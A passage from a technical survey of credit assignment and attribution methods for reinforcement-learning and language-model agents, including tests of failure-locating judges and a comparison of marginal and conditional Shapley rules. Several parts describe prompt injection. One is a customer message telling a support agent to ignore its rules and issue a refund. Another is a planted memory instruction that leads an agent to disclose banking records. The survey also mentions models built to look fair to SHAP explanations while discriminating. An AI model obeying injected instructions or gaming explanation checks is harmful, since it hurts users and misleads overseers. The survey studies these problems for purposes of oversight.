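*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) moves a delayed reward back to the steps that made it predictable. The method trains an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time, to predict the final return from the part of the trajectory it has read so far. The credit for a step is the change in the prediction:

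$$\tilde r_t = \hat G(s_{0:t}, a_{0:t}) - \hat G(s_{0:t-1}, a_{0:t-1})$$

Each prediction except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) notes, the credits therefore add up to approximately the return of the whole trajectory. The learning algorithm then trains on these credits instead of the original reward.

Suppose the prediction for the delivery robot starts at 3, its average return over the four states. After the network has read the low charge, the urgent parcel and the decision to go, the prediction is −10. The depot step gets a credit of −13 and the later steps get zero, so the timing is right. But the −13 doesn't measure the effect of the decision, because the low charge and the urgent parcel already determine the result. A robot that was unable to charge first would get the same credit. Li and colleagues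 make this objection to learned sequence models in general, arguing that they mix up the effects of an agent's actions with chance events in its environment.

RUDDER needs no simulator and no access to the policy, but it needs a varied record of finished trajectories. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, which uses RUDDER as a baseline, starts training the LSTM only after storing more than 256 episodes and seeing at least two different returns. The original RUDDER paper reports that the method significantly outperformed others in all its experiments with delayed rewards. It also warns that RUDDER may not help when rewards are immediate, and that LSTMs have difficulty with very long sequences.

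### Hindsight

Hindsight methods start from a later event and calculate how much more likely it makes an earlier action. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) defines h(a | s, s′) as the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached state s′. If the action has no bearing on reaching s′, this is just the policy's own probability π(a|s). The credit, as *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts it, is the ratio

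$$\frac{h(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

When the coin-tossing robot has a low charge, it gets stranded only if it goes, so the probability that it went, given that it is stranded, is 1. Dividing this by the policy's probability of going, 0.5, gives a ratio of 2. Given a late but safe delivery, the probability that it went is 0, so the ratio is also 0. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) shows how to calculate Q by multiplying each later reward on the policy's ordinary runs by its ratio and averaging the results. For going, this gives 0.5 × (−10) × 2 + 0.5 × 6 × 0 = −10, which is the correct value.

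The ratio does not include the time between the action and the event, so credit depends on the action's relevance rather than its recency. Learning h is also an ordinary prediction task, in which a network predicts the action from the two states. However, *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that it was unclear how to learn these probabilities efficiently from limited data. *Hindsight-DICE* (Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam, 2023) uses the return of the whole trajectory as the later event, instead of a future state.

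All these ratios require a policy that varies its actions. The original robot always goes when it has an urgent parcel, so both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1 whatever happens later. After training, many agents always choose the same action in a given state, so hindsight ratios provide no information about their decisions.

Mesnard and colleagues (2021) used the future differently in their counterfactual credit assignment. As Li and colleagues describe it, a network learns a summary of what happened after the action, and this summary must carry no information about which action the agent took. The credit is the actual return minus the return expected from the state and the summary. If a delivery fails because of a storm, the summary can include the storm, so the robot's decision gets no blame for it. The approach assumes that a network can learn to separate such events from the effects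 of the action.

### Time steps as players

Li and colleagues designed a small test to separate skill from luck. The agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the agent's last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, while on the luck branch a coin toss does. An agent that acts at random gets 0.5 on average on either branch, so the first action has zero advantage whichever branch it selects. Li and colleagues argue that the first action deserves more credit on a successful skill run than on a luck run, because it gave the agent the chance to earn the reward.

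The method computes Shapley values with the steps of a trajectory as the players. It replays a finished run in a simulator, replacing the actions at some set of steps with actions from a baseline policy. Until the replay departs from the original run, the simulator reuses the original actions and chance events. After that, the simulator draws new chance events and the policy chooses new actions. The payoff of the set of steps is the original return minus the replayed return. The Shapley formula divides the total payoff among the steps, so the credits add up to the original return minus the return when the baseline policy chooses every action.

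With the random policy as the baseline, these rules give the first action of a successful skill run a credit of 0.125, the last action 0.375, and every action in between zero. The credits sum to 0.5, which is the reward of 1 minus the random agent's average reward.

The credit an action gets depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline for the delivery robot is always to charge first, the decision to go gets −16, the full difference. With a coin toss as the baseline it gets −8, and with the robot's own policy it gets zero, the same as its advantage. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. With random actions as the baseline, every step got a nearly equal share of the credit, though the shares declined after the door opened. With a baseline policy that could navigate but not use the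 key, the steps after the door opened got almost none. An overseer who wants to compare an action with a particular fallback should therefore use that fallback as the baseline.

Li and colleagues evaluated the credits mainly by training agents on them. In one environment, only the first of 100 actions mattered, and random noise hid its effect. Their algorithm learned the right action in 100 per cent of 1,000 runs. REINFORCE, an early policy-training algorithm, succeeded in about 58 per cent, and PPO, a widely used modern one, in about 5 per cent. In the skill and luck test, several older credit methods matched or beat theirs without added noise, but all did worse with moderate noise. In a third environment, the agent had to resist an early reward at every step of a chain. All the older methods failed by a chain length of 15, although every run started with one perfect trajectory in memory.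 The new credits succeeded on long chains only when combined with a special way of replaying past trajectories.

These results are good evidence that the credits identify the right steps in small simulated worlds. The method assumes that a simulator can restart from any state and that chance events at different steps are independent. Whether anyone can know a counterfactual trajectory outside a simulator is a separate problem.

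*TimeSHAP* (2020) also treats time steps as players, but its payoff is the output of a model that reads a sequence. It extends Kernel SHAP by hiding whole events in the sequence, and it can score events, features or single features within an event. Treating the network's memory as one more feature would instead give the entire past a single score. TimeSHAP could therefore show which earlier frames influenced an Atari agent with a memory, which the blur-based maps of the newest frame cannot. It never runs the environment, so it requires no assumptions about it, but it can explain only how past events led to the present output, not what that output will cause.

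### Learning which steps are critical

Guo and colleagues designed EDGE to work from only a record of states, actions and rewards, without access to the policy, its value function or a simulator. A recurrent network encodes each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how similar data points vary together, captures correlations between steps and between games. A linear regression then predicts the final reward, and its coefficients are the importance scores.

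They tested the scores by using them to sabotage the agent. They identified the 30 steps that were most often critical in 2,000 games the agent had won, then ran 500 new games in which the agent had to act at random at those steps. In the table, RUDDER's steps come from its redistributed rewards, and the saliency steps from gradients of a network that predicts the final reward.

| Game | Change in win rate, EDGE's steps | RUDDER's steps | Saliency steps |
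|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −65.47 | −19.93 | −30.33 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.13 | −32.53 | −29.33 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −43.47 | −21.80 | −37.87 |

EDGE's advantage was large in Pong and small in You-Shall-Not-Pass, a simulated contest between a runner and a blocker. Repairing the agent was much harder than sabotaging it. EDGE identified the critical steps but not what the agent should have done there, so Guo and colleagues replayed lost games with random actions at those steps. They then added the actions that led to a win to the policy, which raised the win rate by 1.21 to 2.91 points.

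The version of EDGE in these tests also gives each step number the same weight in every game. This works when games start from similar positions and develop in similar ways, but not for a robot whose trips all differ, because the fortieth step of one trip doesn't correspond to the fortieth step of another.

StateMask, a method by Cheng and colleagues (2023), scores the state instead of the step number. As *RICE* (2024) describes it, a second network looks at each state and decides whether to let the agent act normally or to replace its action with a random one. The training objective is to keep the average return as close as possible to the original:

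$$\min_\theta \, \lvert \eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi) \rvert$$

Here η is the expected return, π the original policy and π̄ the policy with some actions randomised. The important steps are those that the network does not randomise. Chen and colleagues extended the idea to teams of agents, with one masking network for each agent and a bonus for randomising as many agents as possible. In seven multi-agent tasks, their explanations had 11 to 118 per cent better fidelity than those of the comparison methods.

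The delivery robot example shows a weakness in the objective. Randomising the choice at the depot changes the returns in the four states from +10, −10, +6 and +6 to +8, −2, +8 and −2, but the average stays at 3. The masking network could therefore randomise the robot's only decision in every state without changing the average, and the depot would look unimportant. Such cancellation is unlikely for an agent that acts well, because random actions nearly always make its results worse. It can happen for agents that make serious mistakes, which most need oversight, because a random action sometimes improves their results.

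### Explanations from a language model

Corcoll and colleagues use a language model's general knowledge instead of learning the credits from many trajectories. In their Explanatory World Models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a finished trajectory and lists the earlier events that explain each outcome, with a weight for each. A simple procedure then moves the reward to those events in proportion to the weights. If still earlier events explain one of them, the procedure passes its share back to those earlier events.

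They illustrate this with Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. In one episode, the player collected wood, made a wooden sword and mined stone, for a total reward of 4.0 that arrived only at the end. The first round of explanations moved the reward back to those three achievements. Placing a table and making a pickaxe received credit only in the second round, which explained what had made those achievements possible.

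PPO learned almost nothing in this version of Crafter. LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model, did better, and the new method outperformed both. Its lead grew as episodes got longer, and at a limit of 1,000 steps its return was about twice LaRe's. In WordCraft, a game of combining items into new ones, all the methods solved the tasks that needed two combinations. Only the new method solved those that needed three, and it did nearly as well as a version that used the true recipes.

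The procedure normalises the weights, so the credits always add up to the undiscounted return, even when the explanation behind them is false. The results also depend on the information the language model has about the task. In a video-recommendation test where the model was given mostly anonymous item and tag numbers, the agent did worse than one that received a reward after every recommendation. In another video-recommendation test, a rule derived from an explanation blocked repetitive videos and raised the average return from 3.8 to as much as 13.2. Corcoll and colleagues caution that this gain is not evidence for redistributing rewards.

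### What is available before the action

Many of these methods require the trajectory's final outcome, but an overseer with a veto has to decide before the robot leaves the depot.

| Method | What it needs | What the credits add up to | Available before the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages | Accurate V and Q | Return minus V at the start, apart from luck | Yes |
| RUDDER | Many finished trajectories with different returns | Approximately the return | Yes, after training |
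| Hindsight ratios | A policy that varies its actions | No fixed total | No |
| Counterfactual Shapley values | A simulator and a baseline policy | Return minus the baseline's return | Only by simulating the run first |
| TimeSHAP | A model that reads sequences | Model's output minus its baseline output | Yes, but only for past events |
| EDGE | A record of states, actions and final rewards | No fixed total | Only as a rating of step numbers |
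| StateMask | An environment to train in | No fixed total | Yes, but only as a rating of the state |
| Explanatory World Models | A trajectory that a language model can interpret | Undiscounted return | No |

A rating of the state could still help the overseer recognize when the next decision matters, so that she spends her time on that one and not on a hundred routine ones. But the rating is the same whether the robot proposes to go or to charge first, so she can't use it to decide which action to block.

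### Whether an accurate Q is enough

Someone with an accurate Q might not need any of these methods, because Q already includes every later reward. At the depot, before the robot moves, Q is −10 for going and +6 for charging first. If the overseer wants only the higher expected return, and the reward measures what she cares about, she needs only to compare these two values.

An accurate Q is hardest to obtain when rewards come late. Li and colleagues show that in the simplest form of step-by-step value learning, with a single reward at the end of T steps, information about the reward moves back one step per episode, so it takes T episodes to reach the first action. An agent that never tries the alternative also gathers no experience of its value.

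Even a perfect Q is a single number for each action. The −10 for going could be one loss of 10 at step five, a loss of 2 at each of five steps, or a one-in-ten chance of losing 100. If the Q-values in the other states were the same, a feature attribution of Q would be identical in all three cases, because it divides up the same numbers. If the losses come gradually, the overseer can let the robot go and call it back after the first one. If there is a small chance of a disaster, she may want to block the action even when its expected return is higher than the fallback's. To tell these cases apart, she needs predictions of when the losses will come and which events will cause them.

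## Attribution in language-model agents

A language-model agent creates much of its own input, unlike the delivery robot, whose charge and parcel are already settled when it decides. The agent combines a large language model, which writes text, with software that carries out commands in that text, such as to search the web, edit a file or issue a refund. Its state is the history so far: the user's instructions, the commands, their results and the model's written reasoning. Each new action and its result become part of the state for the next action.

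Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message from a customer telling it to ignore its rules and refund an order. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. An attribution method applied to the refund command could score the agent's decision highest because it comes just before the command, even though the decision resulted from the customer's message.

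### Leave-one-out and incremental attribution

A language model gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) based on the text before it, so an analyst can calculate how probable the agent's recorded action would be under any version of the history. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods that use this probability. Both are forms of behaviour attribution because they explain the action, not its result.

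They divide the history before the action y into parts c₁, c₂, …, cₙ. A part may be a message, a piece of reasoning, a stored memory, or a command together with its result. Leave-one-out attribution deletes one part, keeps all the others and measures how much less probable the action becomes:

$$s_i^{\text{loo}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\bigl[\log p(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_n) - \log p(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1},c_{i+1},\dots,c_n)\bigr]$$

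where |y| is the number of tokens in the action. Incremental attribution, which Chen and colleagues adapt from *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), reveals the parts in the order in which they occurred:

$$s_i^{\text{inc}} = \log p(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_i) - \log p(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

Both scores are marginal contributions of the kind that a Shapley value averages. Incremental attribution uses only the chronological order, and leave-one-out uses only the case where part i comes last. They therefore take little compute, but they can miss a part's importance when another part carries the same information. For agent B and its road sign, hiding either the direction or the distance alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Incremental attribution gives all the credit to whichever comes first. This duplication is common in agent histories because agents often restate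 their instructions and search results in their reasoning.

### A benchmark for causes in long trajectories

Chen and colleagues collected 1,351 trajectories from AgentDojo and two parts of Agent3Sigma, which test whether attackers can manipulate agents. The actions to be explained were 409 steps that advanced the user's task, 532 unsafe actions and 410 refusals. A language model chose one earlier part of each trajectory as the root cause. In one case, the cause was an instruction in the agent's memory that later led it to disclose banking records. Automatic checks confirmed details such as whether the cause came before the action, and a language model judged whether each label made sense. Chen and colleagues report that people also reviewed the labels.

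The table gives the percentage of trajectories in which each method ranked the annotated cause first.

| Action explained | Incremental, cause immediately before | Incremental, cause two or more parts back | Leave-one-out, cause immediately before | Leave-one-out, cause two or more parts back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in the user's task | 100 | 46.9 | 100 | 12.0 |
| Unsafe action | 41.3 | 30.1 | 85.2 | 36.8 |
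| Refusal | 18.0 | 12.7 | 94.6 | 44.6 |

The perfect scores come from very short histories, in which only the system's standing instructions and the user's request preceded the action. Across all three kinds of action, leave-one-out found 92 per cent of the causes immediately before the action but only 30 per cent of those further back. Incremental attribution found 45 and 32 per cent respectively. A rule that always named the part just before the action would have been right in 38 per cent of trajectories, compared with 37 per cent for incremental attribution and 54 per cent for leave-one-out.

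Leave-one-out probably misses distant causes because later parts carry their content forward. If the analyst deletes the customer's message but keeps the agent's decision to refund, the refund command remains likely. Other results from the benchmark fit this explanation. For some unsafe actions, the annotators also marked an attack chain, through which the attacker's influence spread, and an execution chain, through which the agent carried out the harm. On average, the three parts that leave-one-out ranked highest included 64 to 90 per cent of the execution chain but only 21 to 29 per cent of the attack chain, depending on the source of the trajectories.

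The annotated causes are judgements, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some trajectories have other plausible explanations. The right answer can also depend on the auditor's question. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) therefore attaches a question to each action, such as which policy governed it. It separates the source, where the relevant information first took effect, from the intermediate parts that passed it on.

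### Deleting a message and keeping the later ones

Deleting a message often leaves an incoherent history. If the analyst deletes the order lookup, the agent's later reasoning may still mention the delivery date from it. The leave-one-out score then measures how the model responds to a conversation that could hardly have happened. Incremental attribution avoids such gaps because it uses only beginnings of the trajectory, all of which did occur. However, it calculates the probability of a late action, such as a refund, at points where the agent would normally do something else first, such as look up the order.

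Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, rejects deletion because it puts the agent in situations it does not normally encounter. Mahale instead samples a new action for the step from the same policy. The analyst must still choose whether to keep the later steps or rerun them.

Mahale uses a small artificial chain to show how the result depends on whether later steps are held fixed. A retrieval step returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, a later step copies that value 90 per cent of the time, and the outcome is the average of the two values. In the recorded run both are 1. Redrawing the retrieval while keeping the later step fixed lowers the expected outcome by 0.25. Letting the later step respond to the new retrieval, with the same random draw as in the recorded run, lowers it by 0.5. The first method keeps the later step at 1 even when the retrieval changes to 0, a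 combination the agent would produce only one time in ten after retrieving 0. Replacing a message while keeping later messages fixed can likewise produce an unlikely history.

Shah and *CausalFlow* (2026) rerun all the later steps. This keeps the history coherent but redraws every later random choice, so a step with no influence can appear to matter. In Mahale's chain, an irrelevant first step gets the same −0.5 as the retrieval. To address this, Shah blames the last step at which redrawing the action still changes the outcome by a statistically significant amount. In 60 runs of the chain, this rule always chose the copying step. Reusing the original random draws instead gave the retrieval the largest effect in 52 of the runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible. Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, and reusing the draws finds the step whose own action made the difference.

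Running an agent again also requires restoring its environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that an analyst who repairs an error in the history but leaves its damage in place creates a combination of history and environment that could not have arisen. For example, if the agent deleted a file, removing the command from the history does not bring the file back. They also tested 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. When they restored several copies of a saved state and gave each copy's random-number generator the same seed, the copies always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a low failure rate and in 20 at a higher one. The saved states had omitted the generator's position in the original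 run, and restoring it removed all the differences.

### SHAP compared with trace-based diagnosis

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared SHAP and LIME with diagnosis from an agent's execution trace, the log of its actions and their results. They began with a static task, classifying job advertisements as IT or non-IT. When they changed the input slightly, the ranking of important words for a simple word-based classifier stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation for a neural network was 0.61.

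They then ran agents on 50 airline customer-service tasks from TAU-bench and 33 web-research tasks from AssistantBench. GPT-5 read each trace without knowing the outcome and marked which of six rules the agent had broken. In the airline tasks, 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones had inconsistent state tracking, meaning that the agent lost track of facts such as booking details. The success rate was 38 per cent with this fault and 74 per cent without it. On AssistantBench, 48 per cent of failed runs involved a poor choice of tool and no successful run did, but only two runs succeeded.

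To apply SHAP, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict success in the airline tasks from the six marks. Following the user's intent had the highest average importance, at 0.47, while state tracking and correct tool use were both at about 0.42. These scores showed which faults were associated with failure across all the runs, but not where in a run a fault occurred. Diagnosis from the trace identified the broken rule in each run and could link it to particular steps.

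Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution cannot reliably diagnose failures of this kind. Their experiment tests that claim only weakly, because SHAP explained the regression rather than the agent. The regression's inputs included no timing information, so attributing its output to them could not have identified a particular step. They also did not check the trace-based diagnoses against known causes. They acknowledge that the marks depend on a language model's judgement and support mainly correlational conclusions. For example, incorrect tool use was more common in successful airline runs than in failed ones.

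### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A more direct approach is to give a language model the whole trace and ask which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this, Who&When, and early methods identified the annotated step in at most about a quarter of cases. By October 2026, newer models did considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra identified the step in 52 per cent of cases on runs averaging 9 steps. On runs averaging 29 steps, the best result was 39 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.8.

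Small models may contain more relevant information than their answers show. A linear classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on the internal activations of Qwen 7B found the annotated step in 48 per cent of the short runs, compared with at most 14 per cent when they asked the model directly. The classifier learned from labels in the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned where annotators tend to place labels.

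Accuracy is lower on longer, more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents Traverse, a benchmark of runs of up to 200 steps in which people marked the first mistake. Of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the best found that mistake in 27 per cent of software runs and 32 per cent of computer-use runs. A much smaller model trained on such labels did better than these six.

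High attribution scores can come from regularities in the labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on customer-service runs. Most of these agents had given up, and the label marked the step where they did so. Replay confirmed a decisive step, after which the goal was out of reach, in only 11 per cent of the failures. *RecordRoute* (2026) describes a trained system that was 82 per cent accurate on task benchmarks it had not seen. But on unfamiliar agent software it was right in 49.0 per cent of all runs, while always naming the last step would have been right in 49.4 per cent.

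Artificial errors cause a similar problem. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied a benchmark whose designers inserted one error into each run. A simple classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation found 95 to 100 per cent of the errors in two agent systems. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 read whole runs from one of these systems and found only 56 to 59 per cent. In another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66 per cent of inserted errors but only 20 per cent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 per cent of inserted errors and 55 per cent of natural ones.

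### Checking the labels by restarting the agent

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured where runs went wrong instead of asking a judge. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, reconstructed its state at selected steps and let the agent continue many times from each. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates V, with a reward of 1 for success. The falls in V over a failed run add up to the agent's chance of success at the start.

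Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, read the same runs. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where V fell most. V did not fall at 64 of the 95 labelled steps that Shen and colleagues tested, or at 5 of 10 steps labelled by a human annotator. The models tended to mark the point where the agent stated a wrong diagnosis in full or acted on it. Of their 162 labels, 67 came before the largest fall and 88 after it. The largest fall usually came early in the run, often when the agent was only reading files.

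Some of those labels may still be right because, as with advantages, a mistake that the agent nearly always makes produces almost no measured fall. But the measured falls were more useful than the labels for deciding when to restart. Restarting at a point chosen from V raised the expected success rate from 44 to 57 per cent, while restarting at a model's label lowered it by 3 to 8 points.

Many failures also have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined gradually, and Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43 per cent of failed runs on their tasks. Even with an average of 331 continuations per run, Shen and colleagues could not reliably identify the exact step where the chance of success fell most, but they could find a point in every run after which it was very low. They restarted a coding agent in disposable copies of its environment.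 An agent that issues real refunds could not be restarted this way unless the payment system could be simulated.

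## Impossible states and unknowable histories

Explanations of an action usually compare what happened with something that did not, such as a state with one feature hidden or a run in which the agent acted differently. These comparisons can fail in two ways. The environment may never produce the altered state, so the policy's output there is largely an accident of training. Or the altered history may be possible, but the data are not enough to determine how it would have continued. Impossible states mainly affect feature attribution, while unknowable histories affect anyone who investigates a failed run and asks whether another action would have prevented the failure.

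### A key and a door

Suppose an agent observes two features, whether it has a key and whether a door is open. It starts without the key and never drops it once it has it, and it can open the door only with the key. The environment can therefore produce three states: no key and a closed door, a key and a closed door, and a key and an open door. The agent spends a third of its time in each, and its policy is to move forward exactly when it has the key.

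An open door without a key is an impossible state, but a neural network still has an output for it. Let z be the probability of moving forward there. The agent never met this state in training, so no reward directly adjusted z, and its value depends on how the network extrapolates. Two training runs could produce agents with z = 0 and z = 1 that behave identically in every episode the environment allows.

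Suppose an analyst wants a behaviour attribution for moving forward when the agent has the key and the door is open. The coalition functions and scores are as follows.

| Features known | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Key | 1 | 1 |
| Door | 2/3 + z/3 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of the key** | 1/3 − z/6 | 1/6 |
| **Score of the door** | z/6 | 1/6 |

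The two rules differ only when the door alone is known. Under the marginal rule, the analyst keeps the door open and draws the key from all three states. A third of the draws have no key. These draws query the policy in the impossible state, so z enters the average. Under the conditional rule, the analyst uses only states with an open door. The agent has the key in all of them, so the probability is 1.

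With z = 0, the marginal scores are 1/3 for the key and 0 for the door. With z = 1, they are 1/6 each. An engineer who compared the two agents would conclude that only one responds to the door, although both behave identically in every possible run.

The conditional scores are 1/6 each for any value of z, so agents that behave alike get the same explanation. But a policy with z = 0 moves forward if it has the key and ignores the door. The conditional rule still gives the door half the credit, because an open door implies that the agent has the key.

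### The case for each rule

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the marginal rule with a causal argument. It distinguishes the features of the real situation from the numbers that enter the model. In the environment, an open door always comes with a key, but an analyst can feed any pair of numbers into the policy. To find the causal effect of one input, the analyst sets it to a chosen value and leaves the others at their usual distribution, which is what the marginal rule does. On this view, z is a fact about the policy like any other.

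They also tested both rules on linear models, taking a feature's correct score to be its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average. The marginal scores were closer to this standard. But the standard is the effect of changing one input while holding the others fixed, so the conditional rule had little chance of doing better.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) use the axioms to criticise the conditional rule. Under this rule, a feature that the model ignores can still add information about other features, so nullity doesn't guarantee it a score of zero. They add that the uniqueness of Shapley values doesn't favour either rule.

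Their own proposal, Baseline Shapley, replaces unknown features with their values in one fixed reference state. This makes the comparison explicit, but it does not always remove the impossible state. If the reference is the starting state, with no key and a closed door, the key scores 1 − z/2 and the door z/2. If the reference state has a key and a closed door, both score zero and the calculation does not use z.

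The strongest case for the conditional rule is that the marginal rule depends on behaviour that nobody will ever observe. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that this holds for any model whose features constrain one another. If an expression equals zero in every state that can occur, an engineer can add it to the model without changing any real output. In the example, let k and d be 1 if the agent has the key and the door is open, and 0 otherwise. The product d(1 − k) is zero in all three possible states, so every policy of the form

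$$\pi(\text{forward} \mid k, d) = k + z\,d\,(1-k)$$

behaves in the same way, while its marginal scores vary with z.

Someone could exploit a model's behaviour on impossible inputs to hide what it depends on. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data, but its marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a more deliberate version by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real inputs but looked fair on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates.

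Frye and colleagues also constructed a test with a known answer. They generated 10,000 data points, 1 per cent of them outliers, with 20 features each. In a normal point, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden bit. In an outlier, the first five showed the opposite bit, so a correct explanation should give those five the highest scores. The outlier detector they explained classified every point correctly, but the marginal scores picked the wrong features for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest. The conditional scores were wrong far less often. The marginal rule fails because mixing features from different points creates new outliers. This test is better evidence than the linear one because the right answer comes from how the data were generated, not from either rule. But Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the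 data, which an analyst of a real agent does not.

### Problems with estimating the conditional rule

Without the exact distribution, the conditional rule can fail badly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input whose feature values all occur nowhere else in the data. Any one value then identifies the input, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders, the scores are equal whatever the model does. They showed this with a linear model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten features. The seven still had nonzero conditional scores, and a tiny amount of noise in the data made all ten scores identical. Averaging over patients with similar values helped, but the scores then depended on how similar the patients had to be.

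This problem is likely to be common because many agents observe continuous quantities. A car's exact speed and position may occur only once in a thousand recorded trips. The analyst then has to train another model to estimate the conditional averages, as Beechey and Şimşek did, and errors in that model become errors in the explanation.

Redundant features cause a different problem, which Kumar and colleagues work out in general terms. Suppose the agent also observes a light that is on exactly when the door is open. Under the conditional rule, any one of the three features implies that the agent has the key, so each scores 1/9. The key's score has fallen from 1/6, while the door and the light together have 2/9. The agent behaves as before, but the key now looks half as important as the open door. Designers often include overlapping features, such as a robot's position and its distance from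 the goal, so the ranking can depend on how they describe the state.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the rules a "catch-22". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. The marginal rule suits an engineer debugging a network, who may want to know which features affect its calculations, including on strange inputs. The conditional rule is better for someone who wants to know what information the agent's actual behaviour reflects. In either case, anyone reading the scores needs to know which rule the analyst used.

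The marginal rule is easy to overlook when it is a default setting. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use it by default. Beechey and colleagues point out that earlier studies that ran the SHAP package on agents made the unstated assumption that features are independent.

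People may also find the less realistic version easier to read. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) included a variant that draws each unknown feature separately, so even two unknown features can contradict each other. In the key-and-door example, this variant's average output when neither feature is known is 2/3 + z/9, which depends on z. Analysts nevertheless rated it the clearest of the variants.

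Some methods are designed to avoid the choice. *RelShap* (2026) builds known relations between features into the Shapley calculation. In one of its examples, where the model is linear and the first feature determines the second, half of the second feature's marginal score moves to the first, because knowing the first reveals the second. But when only the second is known, the calculation still draws the first from its overall distribution, so it can produce pairs that break the relation.

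Beechey and colleagues consider two alternatives designed for agents. An analyst could train a new policy for every subset of features, but some of these policies might never converge, and the others would solve a different problem and might not resemble the original agent. Or the analyst could mark unknown features with a special value, but an agent that never saw this value in training will not have learned to treat it as "unknown".

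### When the policy determines the reference distribution

Both rules also have the problem that the reference distribution depends on the agent's own policy. If the agent spends a share p of its time without the key, instead of a third, the conditional scores at the open door are p/2 for each feature. The marginal scores are p − pz/2 for the key and pz/2 for the door.

An agent that searches efficiently might spend 10 per cent of its time without the key, and a clumsy one 80 per cent. The key and the door each have a conditional score of 0.05 for the efficient agent and 0.4 for the clumsy one. Yet both agents always move forward at the open door, and neither moves forward without the key. The scores differ eightfold only because the agents search differently, and searching is not the behaviour the scores are supposed to explain. In the same way, an agent's scores for a state can change during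 training even when its behaviour in that state has long been stable.

Impossible states, which no policy can reach, differ from states that a particular policy never visits. A different policy, or an overseer who blocks some actions, might well lead to an unvisited state. The agent's steady-state distribution gives such a state zero probability, so the conditional average may be undefined just when the overseer needs an explanation. An analyst could use the states that the agent and the overseer reach together, but the scores would then explain the agent relative to a different set of situations.

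The environment can also change. If a caretaker props the door open, an open door without a key becomes possible, and z determines what the agent does there. An engineer could not have predicted this behaviour from the conditional scores, because they were the same for every z. The marginal scores did depend on z, but the engineer would learn more by testing the policy in that state directly. For the same reason, it is better to experiment by changing an Atari game itself than by changing the picture on the screen.

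### Counterfactual explanations and reachable states

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different action. For example, if the parcel had been routine, the robot would have charged first. These methods usually look for the smallest such change, and they can also produce impossible states. With z = 0, the smallest change that stops the agent from moving forward at the open door is to remove the key. This leaves an open door and no key, which cannot happen. With z = 1, removing the key alone does not change the action, so the method must also close the door.

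If the search can use only states the environment can produce, it finds the same answer for both agents, a closed door and no key. This explanation needs two changes instead of one, but it describes a situation the agent has been in.

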